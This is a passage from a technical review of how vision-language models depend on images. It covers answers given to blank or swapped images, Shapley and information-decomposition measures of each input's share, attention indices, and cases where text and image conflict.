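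Free descriptions followed a similar pattern. On AMBER, a benchmark in which models describe photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned 47.6% of the listed content when the image was intact, 36.9% when three-quarters of it was black and 13.4% when all of it was black. With the fully black image, about 77% of the objects the model mentioned were not in the original photograph.

### 117 swapped objects

To test whether models use the object itself, Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". They blacked out either the object's exact shape or the whole box around it. They also had Gemini 3 replace the object with an unrelated one and checked the edits by hand, which left 117 usable images. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

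| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

A "yes" after masking can be a sensible inference. If a black shape the size of a baseball glove covers a fielder's hand, there is probably a glove under it. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 84% of the time when a box hid the object, but only 34% of the time when the picture showed something else in its place. A model that ignored that part of the picture would have answered the same way in both cases.

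Wrong answers are harder to excuse when the image is swapped, because the correct answer is now "no". Every model still answered "yes" at least a quarter of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 did so more than half the time. With 117 images, each rate has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the differences among the three models at 34–37% mean little.

The answers alone also don't show how far the swaps moved the probabilities. For POPE questions whose answer is "yes", the average log-odds of "yes" against "no" fell from 4.56 to 2.20 with the outline black, 1.14 with the box black, 1.05 after a swap and −0.14 with the whole image black. In log-odds, the swap therefore produced three-quarters of the shift that a fully black image did. It reduced the typical odds of "yes" from about 96 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so "yes" was still more likely than "no" in many cases.

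### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured such shifts directly. A detection model located the object or feature that each question asked about, and Zhang blurred only that region. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with the original and the blurred image:

VSI = Σ p(y | image) · log[p(y | image) / p(y | blurred image)].

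The sum runs over possible next tokens y. It is an average of log ratios, weighted by each token's probability with the original image, and it equals zero if the blur doesn't change the probabilities.

Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. For six VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the insensitive share ranged from 40% to 97% across POPE, MMVP (which tests basic visual distinctions) and HallusionBench (which includes charts and illusions). Zhang describes these outputs as unchanged in the introduction but, more accurately, as "nearly unchanged" in the abstract. If a model's confidence in "yes" drops from 90% to 78% on a yes-or-no question, the sample's VSI is still just under 0.05. The share depends on the threshold. In a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% fell below 0.05 and 24.5% below 0.01.

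The highest shares typically came from HallusionBench, where blurring one region works poorly because the questions often concern whole figures. On about 19% of that benchmark's samples the detector failed, so Zhang blurred the entire image instead. When Zhang did this for all 200 questions in the Qwen3-VL-8B sample, only 6% stayed below the threshold, which suggests the model responded to the picture even when blurring one region had little effect.

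Zhang blames a disconnect between the vision encoder and the language model, citing results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal vectors. On 83 insensitive samples, probes on the encoders' output told blurred images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most probable token changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first to get a "gap" of 0.66 to 0.71. The two figures are on different scales, though, because a probe gets 50% by guessing while a change rate starts at zero. Zhang also chose the 83 samples because Qwen3-VL-8B's output barely changed on them.

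A blur can be detectable without hiding the object. A blurred bus may still be recognizable as a bus, and then the answer should stay the same. The probes were more accurate on sensitive samples, at 86–91%, so the blur may have damaged the insensitive ones less. That could also help explain why different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this agreement to similar pretraining.

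Low sensitivity to blurring the image was a poor guide to errors. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B answered all of the most sensitive fifth of questions correctly, but it also got 89.5% of the least sensitive fifth right. On MMVP, the least sensitive fifth had fewer errors than the most sensitive fifth, 15% compared with 25%. The clearest signs that models neglected the image are 11 samples on which three models were all confidently wrong and blurring hardly affected any of them.

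### When should a model stop answering?

If an image deteriorates far enough, the model should decline to answer. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gradually added noise or blur to medical images, ending with a black image. The model could choose "I don't know" at every step. They followed only cases that a model had first answered confidently and correctly. Of the three models they screened, only MedGemma had enough of these cases. LLaVA-Med was almost never confident, while Ovis declined nearly every question on two datasets and always chose the same answer letter on the third.

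Hao and Floresca define the breaking point as the first step at which a model gives confident, correct answers no more often than it would be right by always choosing the most frequent answer. On retinal photographs, MedGemma still answered at that point in 65% of cases under noise and 16% under blur. The rate was 84–87% for yes-or-no radiology questions and 100% for skin lesions.

They call all these answers mirages, whether right or wrong. This stretches the term, because the model still had a degraded image. At the breaking point for radiology under noise, the model still answered correctly in 67% of cases and wrongly in only 17%.

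The black images are more informative because they contain no evidence. Of 128 radiology answers, 37 stayed correct through every level of noise and the black image, and in 34 of those the correct answer was "No". With black images, MedGemma gave the same letter for all 346 skin lesions. It declined all 256 retinal questions when "I don't know" was the last option, but none when the researchers moved that option to the beginning or the middle.

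### Can models tell that evidence is missing?

Use of the "unknown" option on POPE was similarly erratic. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78%, but neither chose it for a black image. The other five models rarely used it for either kind of image.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 VLMs on questions from ten fields. They paired each question with its own image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field and a black image. Their mirage rates range from 57.3% to 75.0%, where 75% is the highest possible rate because a quarter of the images were valid. For the invalid images alone, the rates are 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. The judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty, so an accurate description of the wrong image would also have counted as a mirage.

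Those rates dropped to 15%, 16% and 24% when the prompt included an instruction to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. These models can often detect a bad input, but they don't act on it when given an ordinary prompt. The instruction didn't help BLIP-2, which accepted all the invalid images.

Miah and colleagues also built a separate detector from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It compares the question with image patches at successive layers of CLIP's vision encoder, on the assumption that relevant patches match more strongly in later layers. The detector let through 10% of invalid images, but it could not distinguish the right chest X-ray from a wrong one. It scored 0.497 on that task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a detector also cannot show whether the VLM uses an image that passes.

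*Mirage Probes* looks in a VLM's hidden states for signs that it is neglecting the image it has been given. The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage if, without the image, it said that it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty. To limit the influence of wording, they paraphrased each question and paired versions that had the same image but opposite labels.

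Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label with 57–75% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. A text baseline given only the words of the response reached 45–67%. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, but in one case by little more than a percentage point. On the larger set of unpaired examples, the text baseline was more accurate in all eight comparisons, so much of the apparent signal there could come from wording. Probes trained on the difference between hidden states with and without the image did better, at 71–97% on the paired data. But the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image, so these probes may partly recover the labelling rule.

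*Mirage Probes* hypothesizes two mechanisms for mirages but does not test them causally. The model may answer from textual biases, or it may form a "spurious image", an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. Part of the evidence comes from the Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how much the question's text raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with a bare "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the index was 1.20 on the exam questions of MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD's radiology questions, where the text did not help and the model might have relied on spurious images instead. However, Hao and Floresca calculated an average of 1.84 for MedGemma on VQA-RAD's yes-or-no questions, so the index depends heavily on the model and the answer format.

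### Teaching models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the training objective. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher average training loss than the best model that uses them, by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this difference is close to zero, and training hardly penalizes a model for ignoring the picture. Standard training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them.

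The proposed remedy first trains the connector to match questions with the right images. A second stage, called support completion, shows the model each training question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, and trains it to decline to answer for the last three. In 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which results improved and which got worse.

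| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid images declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

In those four runs, the models wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. In one run, InternVL3-8B declined 44%, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. In one Qwen run, making the first token of a refusal less probable cut wrongly declined images from 29% to 10% but raised the mirage rate from 6% to 10%.

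Training had little effect on cases the examples did not cover. Training with only valid and black images eliminated mirages on black images, but the mirage rate on wrong images was still 92%. Training the models to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. The full method also did not make the model better at using the images it had. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2% on HallusionBench before training and 56.7% after, a difference within sampling error.

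## Can each input's share of an answer be measured?

Removing or altering an image shows whether the output depends on it. Some researchers want a more specific figure, the modality contribution, the share of an output that a measure assigns to the image or to the text. These figures differ between measures. On visual question answering, one measure puts the text's share at 59% for LLaVA-1.5, and another puts it at 87% for BakLLaVA, which has the same design but a different language model. Part of the difference comes from how each measure treats information that is useful only when the model has both inputs.

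### Shapley values

Suppose a model answers a four-option question, and its score is the probability it gives to the correct option. With neither input it scores 0.25, the same as guessing. It scores 0.50 with the text alone, 0.30 with the image alone and 0.90 with both. The two inputs together add 0.65, and the problem is how to divide that gain between them.

The division depends on which input comes first. If the text comes first, it adds 0.25 and the image then adds 0.40. If the image comes first, it adds only 0.05 and the text then adds 0.60. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages each input's contribution over the possible orders. The text gets (0.25 + 0.60)/2 = 0.425 and the image gets (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225, so the text's share is 65%.

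Removing the image from the full input loses 0.40, or 62% of the gain, and removing the text loses 0.60, or 92%. The two losses add up to more than the whole gain because both include the 0.35 that appears only when the model has both inputs. The Shapley value splits that 0.35 equally between image and text, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model's behaviour requires it.

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

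φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's score when given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The method runs the model once for each combination of inputs, so two inputs require four runs, and each further input doubles the number.

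### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, apply the same idea to individual word tokens and image patches. They hide words behind a mask token and black out patches, then estimate each Shapley value from a random sample of combinations. The text share is

Σ|φ| over text tokens / Σ|φ| over all tokens.

The absolute values make a large difference. Suppose the token values in the example add up to the same totals as before, which they need not do in practice. All the text tokens raise the score, but some patches raise it by a total of 0.325 and others lower it by 0.100. The image's net contribution is still 0.225, but its absolute contribution is 0.425, so the text share falls from 65% to 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because they wanted to know whether a token has any effect, whatever its direction. One drawback is that sampling errors also count as contributions,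 because the estimated value of a patch with no effect will still usually be slightly above or below zero.

MM-SHAP was designed to avoid a weakness of accuracy-based tests, which can miss a model's use of the image. Suppose a model is given a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat. The correct answer is that they don't match, and that answer usually stays correct if another picture replaces the dog. Accuracy therefore doesn't fall, even if the model relied heavily on both pictures.

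Parcalabescu and Frank tested older encoder models, which score image-text pairs or choose from a fixed list of answers. On VALSE, a benchmark that changes one phrase in a caption to make it wrong, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF. Text share barely correlated with accuracy. One version of ALBEF rejected every correct caption, yet its text share was an unremarkable 62.4%. So a balanced share is not evidence that a model combines its inputs well.

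### Answers and explanations

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends MM-SHAP to four VLMs that generate text, each with 7 billion parameters. For every generated token, Parcalabescu and Frank divide each input token's Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values across all input tokens. They average these ratios over the generated tokens, then sum the absolute values of the averages separately for text and image.

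The table shows text shares for 100 VQA questions. The models explained some answers afterwards, and in a separate condition reasoned before answering.

| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Text outweighed the image in every task, with a share of 84–97% for answers and about 60–89% for explanations. The image's share was larger for explanations than for answers in all four models, but only by one to three percentage points in mPLUG-Owl3, the newest.

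The high text shares partly reflect what counts as text. The multiple-choice prompts, for instance, contain the options, instructions and a final phrase that leads the model to write a letter. Hiding that phrase may sharply lower the letter's probability, however well the model reads the picture. The phrase then adds to the text's share, although it contains no evidence about the answer.

In the comparison with explanations, some of the change in shares could come from the averaging. The averages keep their signs, so if a patch or text token makes one word of an explanation more likely and another less likely, its effects partly cancel out. An explanation has more words over which this can happen.

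Parcalabescu and Frank also compared how much each token contributed to a model's answer and to its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 if the lists have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On VQA it was 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3, 0.22 for BakLLaVA and −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's explanations evidently drew on different parts of the input than its answers did. The calculation took about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which helps explain the small samples.

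### Keeping the sign

An absolute share can't distinguish an image that supports the language prior from one that opposes it. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, therefore keep the signs and change the score that the inputs divide:

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p_text, p_none and p_S are the model's answer distributions given only the text, no inputs, and only the inputs in S. A positive value means that an input moves the answer towards the one the model would give without the image. The Language Prior Bias score (LPB) is the average of the text tokens' values minus a smoothed measure of how far the image moves the answer away from that text-only answer.

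The researchers tested nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, whose images contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The benchmark makes a strong relationship between LPB and accuracy likely, because there are only two options and common sense usually favors the wrong one. On ordinary yes-or-no questions from POPE and VQA v2, a randomly chosen error by Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen correct answer only 63–64% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no relationship.

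Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues caution that the score is meaningful only if the question requires the image. If someone asks what colour people associate with stop signs, the text-only answer is right and a high LPB is appropriate. They also advise against ranking models by average LPB, since its scale depends on each model's text-only distribution. Their method is practical for large samples because a small network trained to predict the Shapley values takes 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for their reference sampling method.

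### Shuffling the inputs

The perceptual score, from Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, needs only the model's answers and the correct ones. It replaces each image with one from another test example and measures the loss of accuracy:

perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy with shuffled images) / Z.

Z is either the model's normal accuracy or the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Shuffling the questions instead of the images gives a score for the text. If the scores in the worked example are accuracies, and shuffling an input lowers accuracy as much as removing it, the first choice of Z gives the image 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, and the text 0.67. The second gives them 0.53 and 0.80. Neither pair adds up to one, so these scores are not shares.

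Gat and colleagues found that newer, more accurate models for visual question answering tended to have lower image scores than older ones. The shuffling itself can also lower a score. The replacement image may come from an example with the same answer or a different answer, and *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these two cases can have opposite effects that cancel in the average.

Parcalabescu and Frank rejected the conclusion that LXMERT favours text, citing the 41.9% text share they had measured on captions. They measured higher text shares on VQA (51.5%) and GQA (57.8%). LXMERT's perceptual scores on VQA were 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text, which would correspond to a text share of 56%. Both measures therefore lean slightly towards text on VQA, the task that both papers studied.

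### Testing for interaction

A model could use both inputs without combining them in any interesting way. It might compute one score for each answer from the text and another from the image, then add them. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for this with empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). They run the model on every text in a dataset paired with every image, including the mismatched pairs. For text t and image v, the projected score is

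f̂(t, v) = average of f(t, ·) + average of f(·, v) − average of f over all pairs.

The first term averages over all images and the second over all texts. The projected scores are the closest approximation to the model's scores, in squared error, that can be made by adding a text score to an image score. If accuracy falls when the projected scores replace the model's own, the interaction between text and image was improving the model's accuracy.

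With the projection, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. These drops are expected because the question determines which part of the picture is relevant. Hessel and Lee also tested seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging sentiment or predicting popularity. On six of them, the projection caused essentially no loss in performance, even where the original model had outperformed a simpler additive model.

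A model can use the image and still show no loss under EMAP. If the image changes every answer by adding a fixed amount to each option's score, regardless of the text, the projection reproduces the model exactly. Fitted evidence weights, another way to compare the inputs, also assume that the inputs' effects add in this way. A large loss shows that the inputs interact but not which matters more, so it doesn't measure their shares either.

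EMAP also requires a lot of computation, since a dataset of 500 examples produces 250,000 pairings. The model must score the same list of possible answers for every pairing, so EMAP suits models that pick from a list better than models that write free text.

### Decomposing the information

Partial information decomposition gives the interaction a category of its own. It starts from mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer from knowing an input, and divides the total into four parts:

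I(image, text; answer) = R + U_image + U_text + S.

R is redundant information, which either input provides alone. U_image is unique to the image, and U_text is unique to the text. S is synergy, the information available only from the two together. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) explains that these parts must agree with ordinary mutual information. The image alone provides R + U_image, and it adds U_image + S when the text is already known.

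A simple exclusive-or case consists entirely of synergy. The question is either "Is the lamp on?" or "Is the lamp off?", and the picture shows the lamp on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. Either input alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, but together they determine the answer. Synergy is therefore one bit, and R, U_image and U_text are zero. An additive model can't represent this rule, as Hessel and Lee note.

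In general, measuring the information from each input alone and from both together gives three equations for four unknowns, so the decomposition needs another rule. The usual rule considers every joint distribution that preserves the observed relationship between each input and the answer. Synergy is the information the two inputs actually provide together minus the smallest amount that any of these distributions allows. Estimating the distributions requires many examples, and researchers have to approximate them because images and sentences are too varied to count directly.

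Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, group the models' internal vectors into clusters and estimate the four parts from those. They then define the text share as

U_text / (U_text + U_image).

For four VLMs with between 500 million and 7 billion parameters, the measured share ranged from 48.6% to 65.2% across the benchmarks and averaged about 56%. LLaVA-1.5's 59% on VQA comes from these measurements.

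The formula leaves out both redundancy and synergy. In the lamp example it gives zero divided by zero, and with real data, estimation errors would determine the result. Leaving out synergy is odd in a measure of how models combine images and text, especially as the published version of the paper (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) attributes the imbalance to low synergy.

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) tested 26 models on four benchmarks and got different results. They used the models' probabilities for the answer options, and replaced one input's vectors with random noise to see how the models answered from the other input alone. Most of the information was either synergy or unique to the text, while redundancy and image-unique information were consistently small. Synergy was high on MMBench and POPE,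 and lower on PMC-VQA, which tests medical knowledge, and Reefknot, which tests for hallucinations.

If image-unique information is that small, a share based only on unique information should heavily favour text, not split 55 to 45. One paper analyses clusters of internal vectors and the other analyses answer probabilities, so neither result directly refutes the other. But the 55–45 split clearly depends on the method. The images could still have been useful despite their small unique part. A picture rarely indicates an answer until someone asks a question, so most of what it contributes will appear as synergy.

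### Counting attention

Attention weights are much cheaper to collect, since the model computes them anyway. Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, examined UNITER, an encoder with a special token at the start of the sequence that gathers information for the final prediction. Their modality importance score for an attention head is

I_M = Σ αᵢ over the tokens i in modality M,

where αᵢ is the weight from the special token to token i. Averaged over captioned photographs, the text scored higher than the image, especially in the middle layers. The two scores don't sum to one, because they exclude attention to the special tokens themselves.

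Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, adjust for the number of tokens. If A is the total attention that the generated tokens pay to an input and N is its number of tokens, their two indices are

Modality Dominance Index = (A_text / N_text) / (A_image / N_image)

Attention Efficiency Index = [A_text / (A_text + A_image)] / [N_text / (N_text + N_image)].

The dominance index compares attention per token between text and image, and the efficiency index divides the text's share of attention by its share of tokens. On both indices, values above 1 favour text. In the last two layers of five VLMs answering MMMU-Pro questions, the dominance index ranged from 17 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 33 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's efficiency index was 4.2.

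Wu and colleagues interpret these figures as text dominance, but the dominance index depends heavily on the number of tokens. If there are ten visual tokens for every text token and both inputs receive the same total attention, the index is 10. In a test with an audio model, the researchers repeated the audio tokens five and ten times, which added no new sound. The index in the last layers rose from 1.16 to 6.73 and 8.70. If total attention to the audio and the text had stayed the same, the repetition alone would have raised it to 5.8 and 11.6. The extra tokens therefore account for about as much of a rise as the test found, and the results show no clear shift of total attention towards text. Compressing LLaVA's visual tokens reduced its index from 10.23 to 0.86.

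Even an exact measure of attention would not show how much each input contributes to an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank use salt as an analogy, since a small amount can determine how a dish tastes. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a token made an answer less likely. The gate values of cross-attention layers don't show what the image changes either. In a VLM that places the image before the question, the question tokens can also take in image information in early layers. Later attention to those tokens counts as attention to text, although some of their information came from the image.

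### One case, several answers

The table applies these measures to the original example, with scores of 0.25, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.90. Some of the measures need extra assumptions. For EMAP, the missing text and missing image are treated as the only other inputs in the dataset. The information decomposition is based on a large set of questions with these same scores, where the four answers are equally common and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options. For attention, 50 text tokens are assumed to receive 60% of the total and 500 visual tokens 40%.

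| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss from removing one input | Text 0.60, image 0.40 |
| Shapley values | Text 65%, image 35% |
| MM-SHAP | Text 65% if no token lowers the score, 50% with the mixed patches described earlier |
| Perceptual score, divided by accuracy | Text 0.67, image 0.44 |
| EMAP | Score falls from 0.90 to 0.81 without interaction |
| Information decomposition | Synergy 84–85%, text-unique 14–15%, image-unique and redundant less than 1% each |
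| Share of unique information | Text 96–100% |
| Modality importance | Text 0.60, image 0.40 |
| Modality Dominance Index | 15 |
| Attention Efficiency Index | 6.6 |

The text's share ranges from 50% to 100%, depending on the measure. But the image raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.90 in every row, so this model uses the image.

Even a model that reads images perfectly can have a text share above 50%. Suppose its task is to name the colour of an object. With the picture but no question, it has no task to perform and scores 0, as it does with neither input. With the question alone, it guesses the colour correctly a quarter of the time, and with both it is always right. The Shapley values are 0.625 for the text and 0.375 for the image. The text gets the larger share because it specifies the task, and better vision would not change that.

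In the decoder study, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had a text share of 96% when choosing between a photograph's caption and one that didn't fit, and it chose correctly in all 100 cases. If the wrong captions came from other photographs, as they did in the 2022 study, the text alone would give little indication of which caption was right, so the model must have relied on the image for nearly all its correct choices beyond the 50 expected by chance.

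A small absolute contribution from the image is a better sign of neglect. If the model in the worked example had scored 0.52 with both inputs instead of 0.90, the image would have added only 0.02 to the text-only score.

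## When the prompt's text and the image disagree, which does the model follow?

When the text and the image support different answers, the model's answer shows which one it followed. Such conflicts come up in ordinary use, such as when a caption describes the wrong photograph or a report's text doesn't match its chart. Researchers also create them on purpose by adding an incorrect passage about the image to the prompt.

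Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested this on 5,500 questions from four tasks: everyday photographs (VQA v2), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematics with figures (MathVista) and recognizing the brand on a web page. They paired each question with three kinds of text in turn. Matching text gives the right answer, corrupted text gives a wrong one, and irrelevant text comes from an unrelated Wikipedia article. For a question about the green vegetable on a pizza, the matching text mentions pepper slices and the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets. For web pages, the text was the page's HTML code, and the corrupted version named another brand. The prompt also warned that the text might contain errors.

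The researchers first recorded what each model answered from the image alone and from the text alone. Where these answers differed, they counted which one the model gave when it had both:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers).

The table shows the ratio with corrupted text.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
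| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 41% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74% | 87% | 81% | 41% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

Deng and colleagues call the tendency to trust text over the image "blind faith in text". LLaVA-NeXT-7B is the clearest example. On photographs, it followed the text 86% of the time, whether the text was right or wrong. Its accuracy rose from 79% to 92% with matching text and fell to 29% with corrupted text. But not every model showed this tendency. Text prevailed more than half the time in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and task, and Claude Sonnet was slightly more accurate on photographs with corrupted text than with none.

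The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% on photographs, yet its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Some of that loss probably came from such answers.

Telling the models to focus on the image instead of the text made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Larger LLaVA-NeXT models followed corrupted text less often on photographs, but on documents the ratio fell by only five percentage points between 7 and 34 billion parameters. Placing the text before the image increased text preference in Phi-3.5. Deng and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model favours certain positions. Causal attention may also contribute, because it prevents text placed before the image from drawing on it.

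Fine-tuning helped much more. Training on 1,000 examples with a mixture of text types raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with corrupted text from 29% to 71%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 51% to 83%. But both models became about five points less accurate with matching text. The gains were also smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On MathVista, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose by less than one point.

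Deng and colleagues point to the large amount of text-only data in training as a possible cause. They prove an upper bound on a model's error on image-and-text data, and this bound rises with the proportion of text-only data. But a higher bound doesn't mean the error itself is higher, and the theorem is not about which of two conflicting inputs a model will follow.

### Opposite results on arithmetic and charts

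In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that the same model can respond to conflicts between text and image in opposite ways on different tasks. They tested two kinds of conflict. In the first, the image showed one arithmetic word problem and the text gave another with a different answer. The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP. In the second, called ChartQA-Conflict, each of 229 charts was paired with a written report that gave a different answer to the same question. The prompt called the inputs Source A and Source B so that neither would seem more important.

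The researchers then damaged one source in steps while leaving the other clean. They either blurred the image and added noise, or deleted and replaced up to 35% of the characters in the text. For six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they measured how far the heaviest damage shifted the log-odds towards the clean source. They calculated these log-odds from log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of each answer.

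Five of the six models shifted more on arithmetic when the text was damaged than when the image was, but all six shifted more on charts when the image was damaged. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the median shift on GSM8K problems was 0.02 when the picture of the problem was damaged and 1.98 when the text was. On charts, the shifts were 2.75 for the image and 1.51 for the text.

These figures measure sensitivity to damage, not preference. Damaging a picture that has little influence on the answer can't reduce that influence much, which may be why LLaVA-OneVision's preference on GSM8K hardly changed.

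When the text and image gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna different arithmetic problems, both undamaged, 66% of the written answers that matched either problem matched the text in one run and 60% in another. On charts, it followed the written report only 3.5% of the time, even when the chart was slightly blurred. The damage result also held in both directions for GPT-5.6-Luna, and the chart result held for Gemini-3.5-Flash, which the researchers tested only on charts.

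The cause of the reversal is unclear. It does not require bars and axes, because when Ghosh and colleagues replaced each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers, damage to the image still had the larger effect in all six models. The reversal also remained after an adjustment for how much the damage lowered accuracy when a model had only the damaged source.

But the paper acknowledges that the two kinds of conflict differ in more than the type of image. The chart and the report give different answers to the same question, so the model has to answer from one or the other. The two arithmetic problems don't contradict each other, and the model only has to select which to solve. The log-odds also compare final answers without letting the model work through the arithmetic first. On the arithmetic problems, the log-odds favoured the same source as the model's written answer in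 75% of cases.

### Captions that contradict nothing

Extra text can change an answer even if it is irrelevant to the question. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset in which either the image or the text contains the answer, but not both. A proprietary VLM wrote candidate questions. The dataset keeps a question only if a VLM can answer it from the intended input and from both inputs together, but not from the other input alone. About three-quarters of the candidates failed this test. One question that passed asks for the colour of a flag in a painting, while the caption discusses the Greek myths that the painting depicts.

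The distraction rate is the share of a model's correct answers from one input that become wrong when an irrelevant second input is added. Across seven open models, the rate was 3.4% to 13.6% when irrelevant captions were added to image questions, and at most 0.5% when irrelevant images were added to text questions. This gap may not reflect a preference for text, because the text questions were so easy that every model answered about 99% or more of them correctly from the text alone.

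On 4,757 questions adapted from harder benchmarks, the direction depended on the model. Captions were the greater distraction for two Qwen2.5-VL models, and images were the greater distraction for four others. InternVL3-8B showed no clear difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate was 5.3% for captions and 8.8% for images. Models were generally easier to distract when they were answering from the input they handled less well. One line fits the results for all the models, subjects and inputs fairly closely:

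distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy from the relevant input alone,

with both in per cent. A model with 90% accuracy would lose about 3.6% of its correct answers, and one with 50% accuracy would lose about 14%. Shrinking the images made each model less accurate and more distractible along the same line, so the relationship doesn't come only from differences between models.

The captions mostly changed answers that were already close calls. Before adding a caption, Zhou and colleagues measured the correct option's scoring lead over the best wrong option. If you randomly pick one question where the caption distracted the model and one where it didn't, the first has the smaller lead about 90% of the time.

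Frontier models were distracted less often than open models, but they were still sometimes distracted. On 125 examples with captions written to make a wrong option tempting, the distraction rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with an average of 27.4% for the open models. Warning the open models that the caption might be irrelevant raised their average to 29.9%, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on part of the dataset halved their average to 13.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other benchmarks.

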